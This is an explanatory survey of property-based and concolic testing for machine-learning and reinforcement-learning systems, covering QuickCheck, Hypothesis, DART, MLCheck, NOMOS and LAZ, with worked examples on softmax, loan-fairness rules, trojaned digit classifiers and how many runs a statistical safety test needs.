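# Testing machine-learning and reinforcement-learning systems with property-based and concolic methods

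## The two techniques and the parts of a learning system they can test

Property-based testing and concolic testing both automatically search for inputs that make a program misbehave. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a library checks the rule on many randomly generated inputs. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") starts with an ordinary run of the program and records the conditions that determined its path through the code. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical or arithmetic formula, then computes an input that makes the next run take a different path.

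Researchers developed both techniques for conventional software, where people write every decision into the code. In a machine-learning system, developers write the training code, but training sets the thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine most of what the finished system does. In reinforcement learning, the finished system also acts repeatedly in an environment that responds to it. Testers can apply both techniques to such systems, but what they learn depends a good deal on which part they test.

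### Property-based testing

Property-based testing began with QuickCheck, a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) ask the tester for a property and a generator. A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input, written so that a program can check it. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. A generator is code that produces random valid inputs for the property. QuickCheck comes with generators for common types such as integers and lists, and testers write their own for more specialised types. By default, the library tries 100 inputs and reports either that all of them passed or which input failed. If the reversal rule is mistakenly written with the reversed lists joined in their original order, a single test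 with the lists [2] and [−2, 1] refutes it.

A conventional unit test pairs one input with one expected output. A random input has no expected output worked out in advance, so the property serves as the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is correct. The property may compare the program with a trusted older or slower version, check a feature of the output that is easy to verify, or use a metamorphic relation, which links the outputs of two or more related inputs.

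How much a passing test shows depends on the generator. Claessen and Hughes test a function that inserts an element into an ordered list. They generate random lists and discard the unordered ones. All 100 tests pass, but only 19 use a list with more than one element, because short lists are far more likely than long ones to be in order by chance. In a larger case study, which tests an algorithm that makes two symbolic expressions equal by filling in their variables, over 95% of the relevant tests were of one trivial kind. A purpose-built generator reduced that to 20–25%. The program passed every test with both generators, so the pass results alone did not show the difference.

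MacIver's Hypothesis library brought property-based testing to Python, the language in which most machine-learning code is written. In *Hypothesis 1.0 is out* (2015), he named QuickCheck as his starting point. His later article in Increment, *In praise of property-based testing* (2019), describes how a test runs. Hypothesis first checks its cache for an input that failed last time, and generates new inputs if it finds none. If no input fails, the test passes. Otherwise, Hypothesis shrinks the failing input to a smaller one that still fails and reports the result. Shrinking was an afterthought in QuickCheck, added by an early user, Andy Gill, for his own purposes, but it matters a lot in practice because random failures are large and messy. MacIver's example is a password-hashing library with six adjustable inputs. The shrunk failure had five of them at their minimum and the sixth, the hash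 length, at 513. The fault disappeared at 512, which pointed to a fixed-size buffer in the underlying C code.

A numerical example shows the whole cycle. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities: element *i* of the output is e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over all *j*. Whatever the input, the outputs should add up to one. Hatfield-Dodds (2020), in *Falsify your Software*, compares an ordinary test of this on the numbers 0 to 4 with a property-based one. In slightly simplified form, the property looks like this:

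```python
@given(arrays(float, array_shapes(max_dims=1),
              elements=floats(-1000, 1000)))
def test_sums_to_one(x):
    assert abs(softmax(x).sum() - 1) < 1e-6
```

A direct translation of the formula into code passes the ordinary test but fails the property almost at once, and shrinking reduces the failing input to a list with the single element 710. The largest number that standard 64-bit floating point can hold is about 1.8 × 10^308, and e^710 exceeds it, so the computer stores "infinity", divides infinity by infinity and gets a result that is not a number. Subtracting the largest input from every input first prevents this. The subtraction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the result is mathematically unchanged, and it keeps every exponent at or below zero.

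Properties can be wrong too. Hatfield-Dodds also proposes that multiplying every input by a constant should leave softmax unchanged, but this is false. For the inputs 0 and 1, the second output is about 0.73, and doubling the inputs to 0 and 2 raises it to about 0.88. Adding a constant to every input does leave softmax unchanged. A failing test therefore shows that the code and the property disagree, and the tester still has to work out which to correct.

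### Symbolic and concolic execution

Claessen and Hughes support their use of random inputs by citing experiments in which systematic ways of dividing up the input space did only slightly better on average. Running 20% more random tests would eliminate that advantage. But random testing does badly on a branch that almost no input enters. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) gives the example of a line of C that does something only if a 32-bit integer `x` equals 10. A uniform random draw takes that branch with probability 2^−32, about one in 4.3 billion, even though the required value is written in the program.

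Symbolic execution uses this by running a program on symbols instead of values. An input is *x₀*, and a variable that holds twice the input holds 2·*x₀*. At every `if`, the tool records the condition on the symbols for taking each branch. The path condition is the conjunction of the conditions for the branches taken along one path, and an input follows that path exactly when it satisfies all of them. For the branch above, the path condition is *x₀* = 10, and a solver returns 10 immediately.

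DART, a tool for C programs, combines symbolic execution with real runs. One example in the DART paper is a function with two integer inputs, *x* and *y*, that crashes if *x* differs from *y* and 2*x* equals *x* + 10.

1. The first run uses random values, 269167349 for *x* and 889801541 for *y*. Nothing crashes.
2. During the run, the tool has collected the path condition: *x₀* ≠ *y₀* and 2*x₀* ≠ *x₀* + 10.
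3. It negates the last part and keeps the rest, which gives *x₀* ≠ *y₀* and 2*x₀* = *x₀* + 10.
4. The solver answers *x₀* = 10, with *y₀* as before. The second run crashes.

DART's advantage over random testing grows when a fault needs several exact inputs in order. "DART: Directed Automated Random Testing" also tests a toy air-conditioning controller that receives one integer message at a time. The controller fails only if the first message is 3 (the door closes) and the second is 0 (the room is hot). Two random messages have a one in 2^64 chance of triggering the failure, so at a million attempts a second, random testing would take more than half a million years on average. DART finds the sequence in seven runs, in under a second.

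Concolic tools keep the concrete runs because symbolic reasoning often gets stuck. Godefroid (2012) gives the example of a branch that is taken only if `x` equals `hash(y)`, where no solver can usefully reason about the hash function. A concolic tool has the value of `y` from the last run and the hash computed from it, so it can treat that hash as a constant and solve for `x`. Fixing `y` sacrifices completeness, since the tool may miss paths that need a different value.

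Godefroid and colleagues state that any bug DART reports is real, because the tool has just run the program on an input that triggers it. If the search finishes without finding a bug, it has exercised every path and no input reaches the error. The search can finish this way only if it never had to fall back on concrete values in a way that loses paths. If it neither finds a bug nor finishes, it runs forever.

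### Where the solvers run out

The search seldom finishes on programs of realistic size. Thirty independent branches in a row make more than a billion paths, and a loop adds a path for each possible number of iterations. The DART experiments tested about 400 lines of C that implement an authentication protocol with a known flaw. Under one model of the attacker, the search needed 5 runs to cover all sequences of one message, 85 for two and 6,260 for three. At four messages it found the attack, after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes. Godefroid acknowledges in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that running all feasible paths does not scale to large programs, and Sen's later talk, also titled *DART* (2009), calls the combinatorial explosion of paths a primary challenge.

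Concolic execution is also still limited by the arithmetic its solver can handle. DART's solver handled only linear constraints, so DART fell back on concrete values when a program multiplied two inputs. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but *Agentic Concolic Execution*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, still lists floating-point numbers and text strings among the things existing methods cannot solve quickly, even in formulas of moderate size. Its example is a short program that counts the representable 32-bit floating-point numbers between two inputs and fails if there are 20 or fewer. Between 1.00 and 1.00001 there are 84, so the loop runs 84 times and the path condition grows to hundreds of clauses. Finding the fault required a special version of KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine, and developers spent more than ten months building that version.

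Luo and colleagues instead use language-model agents to summarise and solve the constraints, with a conventional solver among the agents' tools, and check each proposed input by running the program. They report reaching 115–233% higher code coverage than conventional engines and finding 11 previously unknown bugs. The inventors ran this evaluation themselves, and code coverage is only a rough guide to how well a method finds faults, but the results suggest that the earlier limits are easing.

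The arithmetic limit is a serious problem for machine learning. Training code consists largely of long loops of floating-point operations, which the libraries carry out in compiled routines that a Python-level tool cannot trace. Concolic testing is better suited to the logic around the arithmetic, such as configuration, indexing and the rules of a simulated world, and (with special encodings) to small trained networks.

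Testers can apply both techniques to the same property. CrossHair is a Python tool that its developers describe as essentially a concolic testing system, although CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* notes that inputs start out purely symbolic and receive concrete values only when the program needs them. A plug-in, PyPI's *hypothesis-crosshair*, lets the solver supply inputs for a property already written for Hypothesis. The example on its page is the assertion that an integer is never 123456789, which random inputs would almost never refute. The tester writes the property the same way for either technique. A pass also means more or less the same thing, because CrossHair is good at finding counterexamples but cannot, in general, prove that none exist.

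### Four objects of test

In a standard reinforcement-learning exercise, a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which in this exercise is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. An *action* is something the learner, or agent, can do in that state, such as push the cart left or right. After each action, the *environment*, which is the program or physical system the agent acts on, returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the result (say, 1 for every step on which the pole stays up). The *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

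The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes this action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Many algorithms train a neural network to estimate Q-values, and the policy is then to pick the action with the highest estimate.

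A tester who says that such a system "has a bug" could mean a fault in any of four things.

| Object | What the tester varies | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Training and library code | Arrays, their shapes, settings | The result departs from the mathematics or the interface that the code should implement |
| Environment program | Starting states, random seeds, sequences of actions | A next state, reward or end-of-episode signal breaks the environment's stated rules |
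| Trained model as a function | Single inputs, such as an image or one state | The output is wrong for that input, according to some oracle |
| Policy acting over time | Starting states and disturbances, over whole runs | A run reaches a situation that a requirement forbids, or runs do so too often |

Faults are easiest to define in the training code, because it can be checked against a formula. They are also easy to overlook. For example, the code that updates Q-values might keep adding expected future reward after the pole has fallen, when no more reward is possible. The program would not crash and the agent may still learn something, so the only symptom would be a somewhat lower score than the agent could have reached.

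Faults in the environment corrupt what the agent learns. If the program fails to end the episode when the cart leaves the track, the agent will learn to drive off the track whenever that increases its reward. Testing the agent alone will not locate the mistake, because the agent has solved the problem it was given.

A trained model has no such specification. Its developers expect some wrong answers, and they cannot fix one by editing a line of code. They have to change the data or the training and hope that the model's other behavior stays intact. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that tests neural networks without a specification by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steers left on a photograph of a road but steers right, into the guardrail,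 on a slightly darker version. The comparison cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

Running a policy tests something different from querying its network once, because each action changes the state in which the next one is taken. Each push to the left may look reasonable, yet the cart may still end up at the edge of the track. A low total reward is a fault only if it violates a stated requirement. Because starting states, environments and sometimes policies are random, the requirement often has to concern a violation rate, which is the probability that one run breaks the stated property.

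When the pole falls, the cause may lie in any of the four. There is good reason to test the code and the environment first, because a tester can say what the right answer is for them, and a failure of the policy is much easier to interpret once they are no longer suspected.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, which is the share of some listed set of elements that a test suite has exercised. In code coverage, those elements are lines or branches of source code. A low figure is a useful warning because a line that no test has run could contain an undetected bug.

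Code coverage for a trained network is nearly always high and nearly always uninformative. A network multiplies its input by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer. A photograph of a cat and one of a lorry go through the same lines of code in the same order, but with different numbers. Replacing every weight with a random one would turn the output into nonsense without changing code coverage. Pei and colleagues measured coverage on 15 networks, from digit readers to malware detectors, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough for 100% line coverage in every one.

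They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and it passes a single number, its activation, to the units after it. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. For a test set T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N with activation above t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in N)

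(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* refers to every input in T, but the intended meaning is at least one, as in the accompanying text.) The same ten inputs that ran every line of code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75 on activations rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a higher threshold, the same tests cover fewer neurons. Coverage also depends on the network. A complete set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7% of the neurons in one digit reader and 83.6% in another.

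Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage depends on the network's weights. But experiments are needed to determine whether tests that reach more neurons also find more faults.

### Mutation testing

A more direct way to grade a test suite is to plant faults in the program and count how many the suite catches. In mutation testing, a tool or a person makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses this measure because higher code coverage does not always go with better bug-finding. *Teralizer* (2025), which turns ordinary unit tests into property-based ones, has a further reason to use it, because the old and new tests run the same path and so have the same coverage, even if the new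 one catches far more faults.

Softmax again makes a small example. Take the corrected version, which subtracts the largest input first, and make five mutants:

- one leaves out the subtraction
- one subtracts the smallest input instead
- one leaves out the division
- one ignores its input and gives every element the same probability
- one subtracts the largest input plus one

A single test that checks whether the outputs for the numbers 0 to 4 add up to one detects only the missing division, so it scores one in five. The property-based version also detects the first two mutants once it generates large or widely spaced numbers, so it scores three in five. The fourth mutant survives because equal probabilities also add up to one. From this, the tester can see that the tests are missing the property that a clearly larger input should get a larger output.

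The fifth mutant survives every possible test of this kind, because subtracting one more from each input changes the result only by rounding. Testers call such a mutant equivalent. Equivalent mutants are one reason *QuCheck* (2025), a study of property-based tests for quantum programs, treats a score of 100% as unlikely for any large set of mutants. *Etna* avoids the problem by using mutants chosen by hand, each of which is sure to violate some part of the specification. Choosing them takes labour, and the set leaves out any faults that the person choosing did not think of.

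The method assumes, as *Teralizer* explains, that real faults are small deviations from correct programs and that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complicated ones. Studies of source code support these assumptions by finding a correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults. The assumptions fit training code and environment programs well enough, since people write those. They are much harder to defend for a trained network, because no programmer chose the weights and a wrong answer need not come from a small error in any one of them.

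## Writing properties when no correct answer is known

Developers train a model because nobody can write a program that gives the right output for every input, such as the correct name for every photograph. A tester therefore has plenty of inputs but no oracle, meaning no way to determine the correct output for each one, which testers call the oracle problem. A held-out test set helps only in part, because people have labelled its examples but not the inputs that a generator produces. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, treats the oracle problem as one of the two main difficulties of software testing, alongside generating the inputs, and proposes specifications as the way around it.

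A specification can be useful if it rules out some behaviors, even when it doesn't determine the output. A bank may be unable to say whether a particular applicant deserves a loan, but it can say that somebody with no income should not get one and that a pay cut should not turn a refusal into an approval. Both examples come from *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, by Christakis, Eniser and colleagues.

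### What a tester can still state

The simplest rules concern a single output. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a digit reader must return one of ten digits. If a model attaches several labels to the same input, the labels may constrain each other. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2024) uses the rules that a model must label anything it calls a dog as an animal too, and must not label the same thing as both a dog and a cat. A tester can check all these rules on any input without knowing what the input really is.

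Monotonicity rules state the direction in which an output may move. If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, a lending model should not become less likely to approve the loan. Invariance rules specify a change that should not affect the output, such as darkening a road photograph. In *DeepXplore*, a darkened photograph made a self-driving network steer towards the guardrail. Enişer tests models that translate programs between programming languages. One of his 38 properties is that renaming a parameter of the original function should not change how many parameters the translated function has. Symmetry rules specify a change that should alter the output in a known way. If a tester mirrors the cart and pole from left to right, the best push should also switch sides.

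Fairness between individuals is an invariance rule about people. Sharma and colleagues call a model M individually fair with respect to a sensitive feature *s*, such as gender, if for any two inputs x and y:

(x_s ≠ y_s) and (x_i = y_i for every other feature i) ⇒ M(x) = M(y)

Changing only the sensitive feature must not change the decision. This definition of fairness is narrow, because a model that ignores gender but penalises part-time work satisfies it, even if most of the part-time workers in the data are women.

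Rules can also concern training instead of the trained model. For example, shuffling the training examples should not change the predictions of a nearest-neighbour model, apart from ties, because the model just stores the examples and predicts the most common label among the closest ones. Shuffling can change the result of most neural-network training, which updates the weights after each small batch. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards one of two examples, 1 and 3. Taking 1 first moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 1.75, while taking 3 first moves it to 1.5 and then to 1.25. If each step instead moves halfway towards the average of all the examples, the first step moves the weight to 1 in either order. A tester who wants a rule for batch-by-batch training has to use a weaker, statistical one, such as requiring similar accuracy after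 training on several shuffled copies.

### Metamorphic relations and k-safety

Most of these rules compare outputs with each other, which makes them metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation consists of a transformation T of the input and a relation R that must hold between the original output and the new one. For every valid input x, R(M(x), M(T(x))) must be true.

A k-safety property is a rule that a tester can refute by showing k executions of the program. "An applicant with no income gets no loan" is a 1-safety property, because one bad decision refutes it. Monotonicity and individual fairness are 2-safety properties, because refuting them takes two decisions. Computer scientists also call rules over several executions hyperproperties. Metamorphic testing suits them, since the tester can use a metamorphic relation to build the remaining inputs from the first.

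The loan rule says that if the model refuses an applicant, it must also refuse the same applicant with a lower income. With 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval, the formula is:

for all x and y: (y_income < x_income) and (y_i = x_i for every other feature i) and M(x) = 0 ⇒ M(y) = 0

As a test in Hypothesis, it could look like this, where `applicants()` is a generator that the tester has written:

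```python
@given(applicants(), floats(min_value=0, max_value=1))
def test_refusal_survives_pay_cut(x, share_kept):
    y = x.copy()
    y["income"] = x["income"] * share_kept
    assume(predict(x) == 0)     # 0 = refuse, 1 = approve
    assert predict(y) == 0
```

The test fails if the model refuses somebody who earns 30,000 but approves the same person on 24,000. If the bank stands by the rule, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the test does not show whether the refusal was too harsh or the approval too generous.

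The `assume` line makes Hypothesis discard every applicant whom the model approves. The tester could instead omit that line and assert `predict(y) <= predict(x)`, which is logically the same rule, but each approved applicant would then count as a pass whatever the model predicted for `y`. If the model approves 70% of generated applicants, only about 30 of every 100 test cases could reveal a violation.

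### MLCheck: finding counterexamples with a solver

Random pairs are likely to miss a violation that occurs only in a small region of the input space. A solver could search for the violation directly if it had a formula for the model, but many models are too large or opaque to express as a formula. MLCheck, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, instead runs the solver on a simpler model that imitates the original.

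The tester writes the property in Python with two functions, `Assume` for conditions on the inputs and `Assert` for the condition on the outputs, and does not have to write a generator. The tool then works in a loop:

1. It runs the model on random inputs and uses the answers to train a surrogate, which is a smaller model that imitates it. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a small neural network, by default with two layers of ten neurons.
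2. It translates the surrogate into a logical formula and adds the assumptions and the negation of the assertion.
3. The solver Z3 looks for values that satisfy everything. Any solution is a set of inputs on which the surrogate breaks the property.
4. The tool runs the real model on those inputs. If the real model breaks the property too, the inputs join the test suite. If not, the tool adds them to the surrogate's training data and later retrains it.

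Suppose applicants have four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b* is sensitive. To find a violation of individual fairness, the solver has to find two applicants with a₁ = a₂, b₁ ≠ b₂, c₁ = c₂, d₁ = d₂ and different decisions. When the surrogate is a decision tree, each route from the root to a leaf gives a list of conditions much like a path condition.

Every violation that MLCheck reports is real, because the tool has run the actual model on the input that triggers it. A search that finds no violation is much less conclusive, because the surrogate may be wrong for the inputs where the model violates the property.

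Sharma and colleagues tested fairness with respect to gender on two data sets, one of census records and one of German credit applicants. They trained six kinds of classifier on each and compared MLCheck with two specialised fairness testers, SG and AEQUITAS. Their text reports one case in which another tool found more unfair pairs than MLCheck, but their tables show two. SG found 225 pairs to MLCheck's 214 on the decision tree for the census data, and 251 to 155 on the random forest for the credit data. SG and AEQUITAS could not run on one of the six kinds of classifier, which left ten comparisons. MLCheck found more unfair pairs in eight of them, counting the better result from its two surrogates.

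Two of the classifiers tested use training algorithms that are supposed to prevent discrimination. For one of them, MLCheck with a decision tree as surrogate found on average 81 unfair pairs on the census data and 121 on the credit data, while the rival tools found fewer than four in each case. Some of MLCheck's pairs may describe people who could not exist, because in all their experiments Sharma and colleagues switched off the option that keeps each feature within the range found in the training data.

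They also compared MLCheck with Hypothesis on 36 combinations of model and rule, using the rules about related labels. Both tools found violations in 12 combinations. MLCheck alone found them in another five, though for one of these it did so in only a fifth of runs. Neither tool found any in the remaining 19, and nobody knows whether any exist there.

The last comparison is less fair to random testing. It used 10-by-10-pixel images of digits and networks with a trojan. The networks had been trained on poisoned data to give a particular answer, such as "4", whenever a few pixels in the corner had particular colours. The property was that every image with those pixels gets that answer, so a violation is an image on which the attack fails. Hypothesis stopped with an error after about 40 minutes because it could not satisfy the test's assumptions. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the large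 number of features was the cause. Judging by the error message, a likelier cause is that random images almost never have the required colours. If so, a generator that set those pixels to the required colours would have solved the problem.

They then wrote their own adaptive random tester, which spreads its inputs widely. It found violations for most networks trained with 1,000 poisoned images, but for none trained with 10,000. MLCheck with a neural surrogate found violations in every run on both sets. With a decision-tree surrogate it found none on the 10,000-image set, so the choice of surrogate evidently matters a great deal. Sharma and colleagues do not expect the method to work on ordinary photographs, which have thousands of pixels, too many for the solver to handle. The method also cannot handle statistical properties.

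### NOMOS: one language for many kinds of model

NOMOS, by Christakis and colleagues, is mainly a specification language, with a simple testing method behind it. A specification has a precondition on the inputs, a block of ordinary Python that runs the model as often as necessary, and a postcondition on the outputs. The tool compiles this into a test program that draws an input, transforms it, runs the model and checks the relation. Because the block can contain any Python code, the language can express properties involving loan decisions, sound recordings or whole simulated games. The compiled test programs are five to six times as long as the specifications, so the language saves users a fair amount of writing.

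Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven tasks. In one task, COMPAS, the model predicts from criminal records whether somebody will reoffend, and one property is that more felonies should not lower the predicted risk. For handwritten digits, a model that reads a blurred image correctly should also read the sharp original correctly. For hotel reviews, adding complaints should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The researchers ran 5,000 tests per property, repeated everything with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

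| Task | Model | Properties | Violated | Distinct failing tests, all properties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Neural network | 12 | 7 | 960 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 12 | 6 | 295 |
| German credit | Neural network | 10 | 6 | 295 |
| German credit | Decision tree | 10 | 6 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Spoken commands | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 14 |
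| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 | 4 | 3,288 |
| Simulated moon landing | Learned policy | 2 | 2 | 3,459 |
| Simulated walking robot | Learned policy | 2 | 2 | 444 |

Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model. The evaluation shows that violations are common and easy to find, but it does not compare NOMOS with a rival tool, so it does not show that NOMOS finds them better than a competent tester using Hypothesis would.

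The number of failing tests also depends heavily on how the tests build their pairs. Two of the COMPAS properties are that adding misdemeanours should not lower the predicted risk and that removing them should not raise it. Both require that the person in a pair with more misdemeanours get at least as high a risk as the other. For the neural network, however, adding misdemeanours produced 620 failing tests and removing them produced 4. Each test starts with a real person from the test data and generates the other. Adding misdemeanours can create records unlike any in the training data, and people with no misdemeanours have none to remove. The more than hundredfold difference therefore comes from the generator, not from the model or the rule. Reports of violation counts should state how the pairs were generated.

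### LAZ: fewer calls to the model

Running the model takes nearly all the time in such tests, between 93% and 99% for the neural networks that Christakis and colleagues tested, excluding the two simulated tasks. Each call also costs money if the model is behind a paid interface. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis) extends NOMOS with LAZ, a tool that skips any call that can no longer affect the test's result.

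Under the loan rule, if the model approves the original applicant, the test will pass whatever the model outputs after the pay cut, so the second call is unnecessary. LAZ detects such cases automatically. Before each call, it replaces each remaining output with the full range of possible outputs, and it stops if the property is already certain to hold or to fail.

LAZ can also skip runs when a property needs many of them. In the moon-landing task, lowering the ground gives the spacecraft more time, so it should not reduce the number of successful landings in ten attempts. Each test plays ten games from the original start and ten from the easier one, which makes this a 20-safety property. Suppose that after 15 games the policy has won six from the original start and two from the easier one, with three easier games left. It can win at most five games from the easier start, so the property has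 already failed and LAZ skips the remaining five games.

The order of the calls matters too. For the digit rule, a correct answer on the sharp image settles the test, and the network gets 98% of sharp images right, so it makes sense to try the sharp image first. LAZ tries the possible orders on a tenth of its tests and uses the best one for the rest.

Isychev and colleagues reran all 32 NOMOS properties. LAZ found the same number of violations and was 4% to 60% faster on 31 of the properties and 2% slower on the other. It ran a median of 33% more tests per second, which reduces the time for a given number of tests by about a quarter. The share of calls that LAZ skipped ranged from 4% for the walking robot to 47% for digits, with 19% for hotel reviews and 34% for German credit. A two-call test always needs at least one call, so 47% is close to the maximum of 50%.

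The property can fail only on an image that the network misreads when sharp and reads correctly when blurred, so a single answer can show that a test passes but never that it fails. Skipping 47% of the calls for digits means that one of the two answers was enough to decide about 94% of the tests. The great majority of the 5,000 passes therefore come from tests that could no longer fail after the first answer.

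LAZ gives exactly the same verdicts as the full set of model calls, but testers who accept estimates can avoid more of those calls. TestifAI (Arif and Hartung, 2026) predicts a classifier's performance under three or four simultaneous input disturbances from its results under one or two. It needs 60–80% fewer model calls, and its overall robustness estimate has an error of less than 7%.

### When the relation is at fault

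A metamorphic relation is a claim about the task, and the claim may be false. For example, the rule that rotating a picture of a digit should not change the answer is reasonable for a few degrees, but at 180 degrees a 6 becomes a 9. A perfect classifier would then break the rule on every 6 and every 9, about a fifth of a balanced test set. The failures are concentrated in these two classes, and a more accurate model does not have fewer of them. If the generator also picks the angle, shrinking helps to distinguish a false rule from a faulty model. A failure that shrinks to 5 degrees suggests a fault in the model, while one that never shrinks below 150 degrees suggests that the rule is wrong.

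The danger remains when the rules are derived automatically. In *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models*, Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues train a decision tree on the same data as the model and turn each path through the tree into a Hypothesis test. The test generates inputs that follow the path and checks that the model gives the answer at its end. On 21 data sets, nearest-neighbour models scored significantly lower on these tests than in cross-validation, which tests a model on labelled examples held back from training. Durelli and colleagues conclude that their tests examine the models more thoroughly.

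But the expected answers come from the tree, and the tree can be wrong. In the paper's example, which uses a set of iris measurements, the expected species is *versicolor* for any flower with petals 1.00 to 4.95 cm long and 0.80 to 1.65 cm wide. The shortest *versicolor* petal in that data set is 3 cm long, and petals of about 1 cm belong to another species, *setosa*. A nearest-neighbour model given a 1 cm petal would reasonably answer *setosa* and fail the test. A lower score can therefore mean either harder tests or more errors in the expected answers, and the experiment does not separate the two.

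Other relations hold on average but not in every case. NOMOS lengthens the complaints section of one hotel review by adding the complaints section of another, which usually makes the review more negative. But a guest may have written "nothing at all, we loved it" there, and adding that to a lukewarm review should improve the predicted sentiment. In about 16% of tests, the network broke the rule that added complaints make a review more negative. Some of those failures are surely the network's mistakes, but finding out how many requires reading a sample of the failing pairs.

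Chance can also make a correct random system appear to break a rule. Suppose a policy correctly wins 80% of games from an easy start and 70% from a hard one. If a test plays ten independent games from each, the policy will win more games from the hard start about 22% of the time. Christakis and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both starts the same random numbers. Removing it requires stating the rule in terms of probability and deciding how many games to play.

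A relation can also be true but too weak to rule out a useless model. A model that refuses every applicant satisfies the loan rule, individual fairness and every monotonicity rule. A digit reader that always answers "3" satisfies the blurring rule, and a spacecraft that always crashes satisfies the landing rule because its win count is zero in both cases being compared. This error is harder to notice because it produces no violations. Of the six NOMOS properties that no model violated, four held because the feature in question almost never affected the output. For example, the models more or less ignored a certain kind of offence rather than learning that it should raise the risk.

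Testers can guard against this with fairly little effort. They can count how often the transformation changed the output, and distrust a pass if it almost never did. They can also run the test suite on a constant model as a deliberate mutant. If that model passes every test, the suite needs a rule that forces the answers to differ, such as one applicant whom the bank must refuse and another whom it must approve. Measuring accuracy on labelled data serves the same purpose, and these properties are not meant to replace it. Accuracy is not enough by itself, though. As Christakis and colleagues point out, a perfectly accurate model could violate a property that a less accurate one satisfies.

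A weak property is worth testing because a single violation can reveal a fault, even if the property rules out very few behaviours. The rule that softmax outputs add up to one is weak, but it exposed the overflow at 710. A model can satisfy individual fairness by refusing everybody, but testing for this property still showed that two training algorithms did not achieve the fairness they were designed for.

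Christakis and colleagues also checked whether violations are worth fixing. They trained ten moon-landing policies in the normal way and ten by a method that regularly tested the policy and restarted some practice games from positions where it had broken the rule. They then paired the runs and compared the policy with the fewest violations from each. The guided method's policy had fewer violations in eight of the ten pairs and the same number in the other two. Its highest-scoring policies also earned more reward in nine of the ten pairs, with an average of 229 against 207. The rule does not involve reward, so this is evidence that the violations marked real weaknesses. It is not conclusive, because practising from more varied positions may have helped by itself, and there was no comparison with policies that practised from equally unusual positions where the rule had held.

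## Assertions about random behaviour: how many runs, and what a pass means

Even if a policy for crossing a frozen lake chooses the best direction at every step, the agent can still slide into a hole because the ice sometimes carries it sideways. A test asserting that the agent never falls in will eventually fail even a good policy. The test must instead require the agent to stay out of the holes in any one run with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the highest acceptable violation rate.

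The people responsible for the system's requirements should set p, because it depends on how often the system will run and how much harm a violation does. If p is one in 1,000, a delivery robot that makes 1,000 trips a day can break the rule about once a day. That may be acceptable if a violation means a late parcel, but not if it means a collision. The requirement must also specify the length of a run. If a violation is equally likely at every step, a 1% limit over 100 steps is as strict as a limit of about 0.01% on each step.

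Some rules must hold on every run, even though the program is random. A sorting routine that uses random numbers must still sort every list, so a single violation proves a fault. The tester needs many runs because the fault may appear only with certain random numbers.

### From a violation rate to a number of runs

Suppose that each run breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so k runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. The tester chooses ε, the acceptable chance of missing such a program, and needs enough runs that

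(1 − p)^k < ε, which means k > ln ε / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, ln ε is −3.912 and ln(1 − p) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 389.2, so the test needs 390 runs. For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, it needs 2,995.

Lowering p adds far more runs than lowering ε. In the second example, cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of runs from 2,995 to 6,905, while cutting p from 0.001 to 0.0001 with ε kept at 0.05 raises it to 29,956.

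The same formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate after n runs without a violation. The 95% bound is the rate p that would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n. For example, 300 clean runs bound the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, and QuickCheck's default of 100 tests bounds it at about 3%. Establishing a very small bound takes far more runs than most testers can perform.

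In this test, "95% confidence" means that a bad policy has a 95% chance of failing. The chance that a policy that passes is good can be much lower. Suppose a team tests 100 policies with 299 runs each, the number for p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Ninety have a violation rate of exactly 1%, and the other ten never break the rule. On average, four or five of the bad policies will pass, along with all ten good ones, so nearly a third of the policies that pass are bad.

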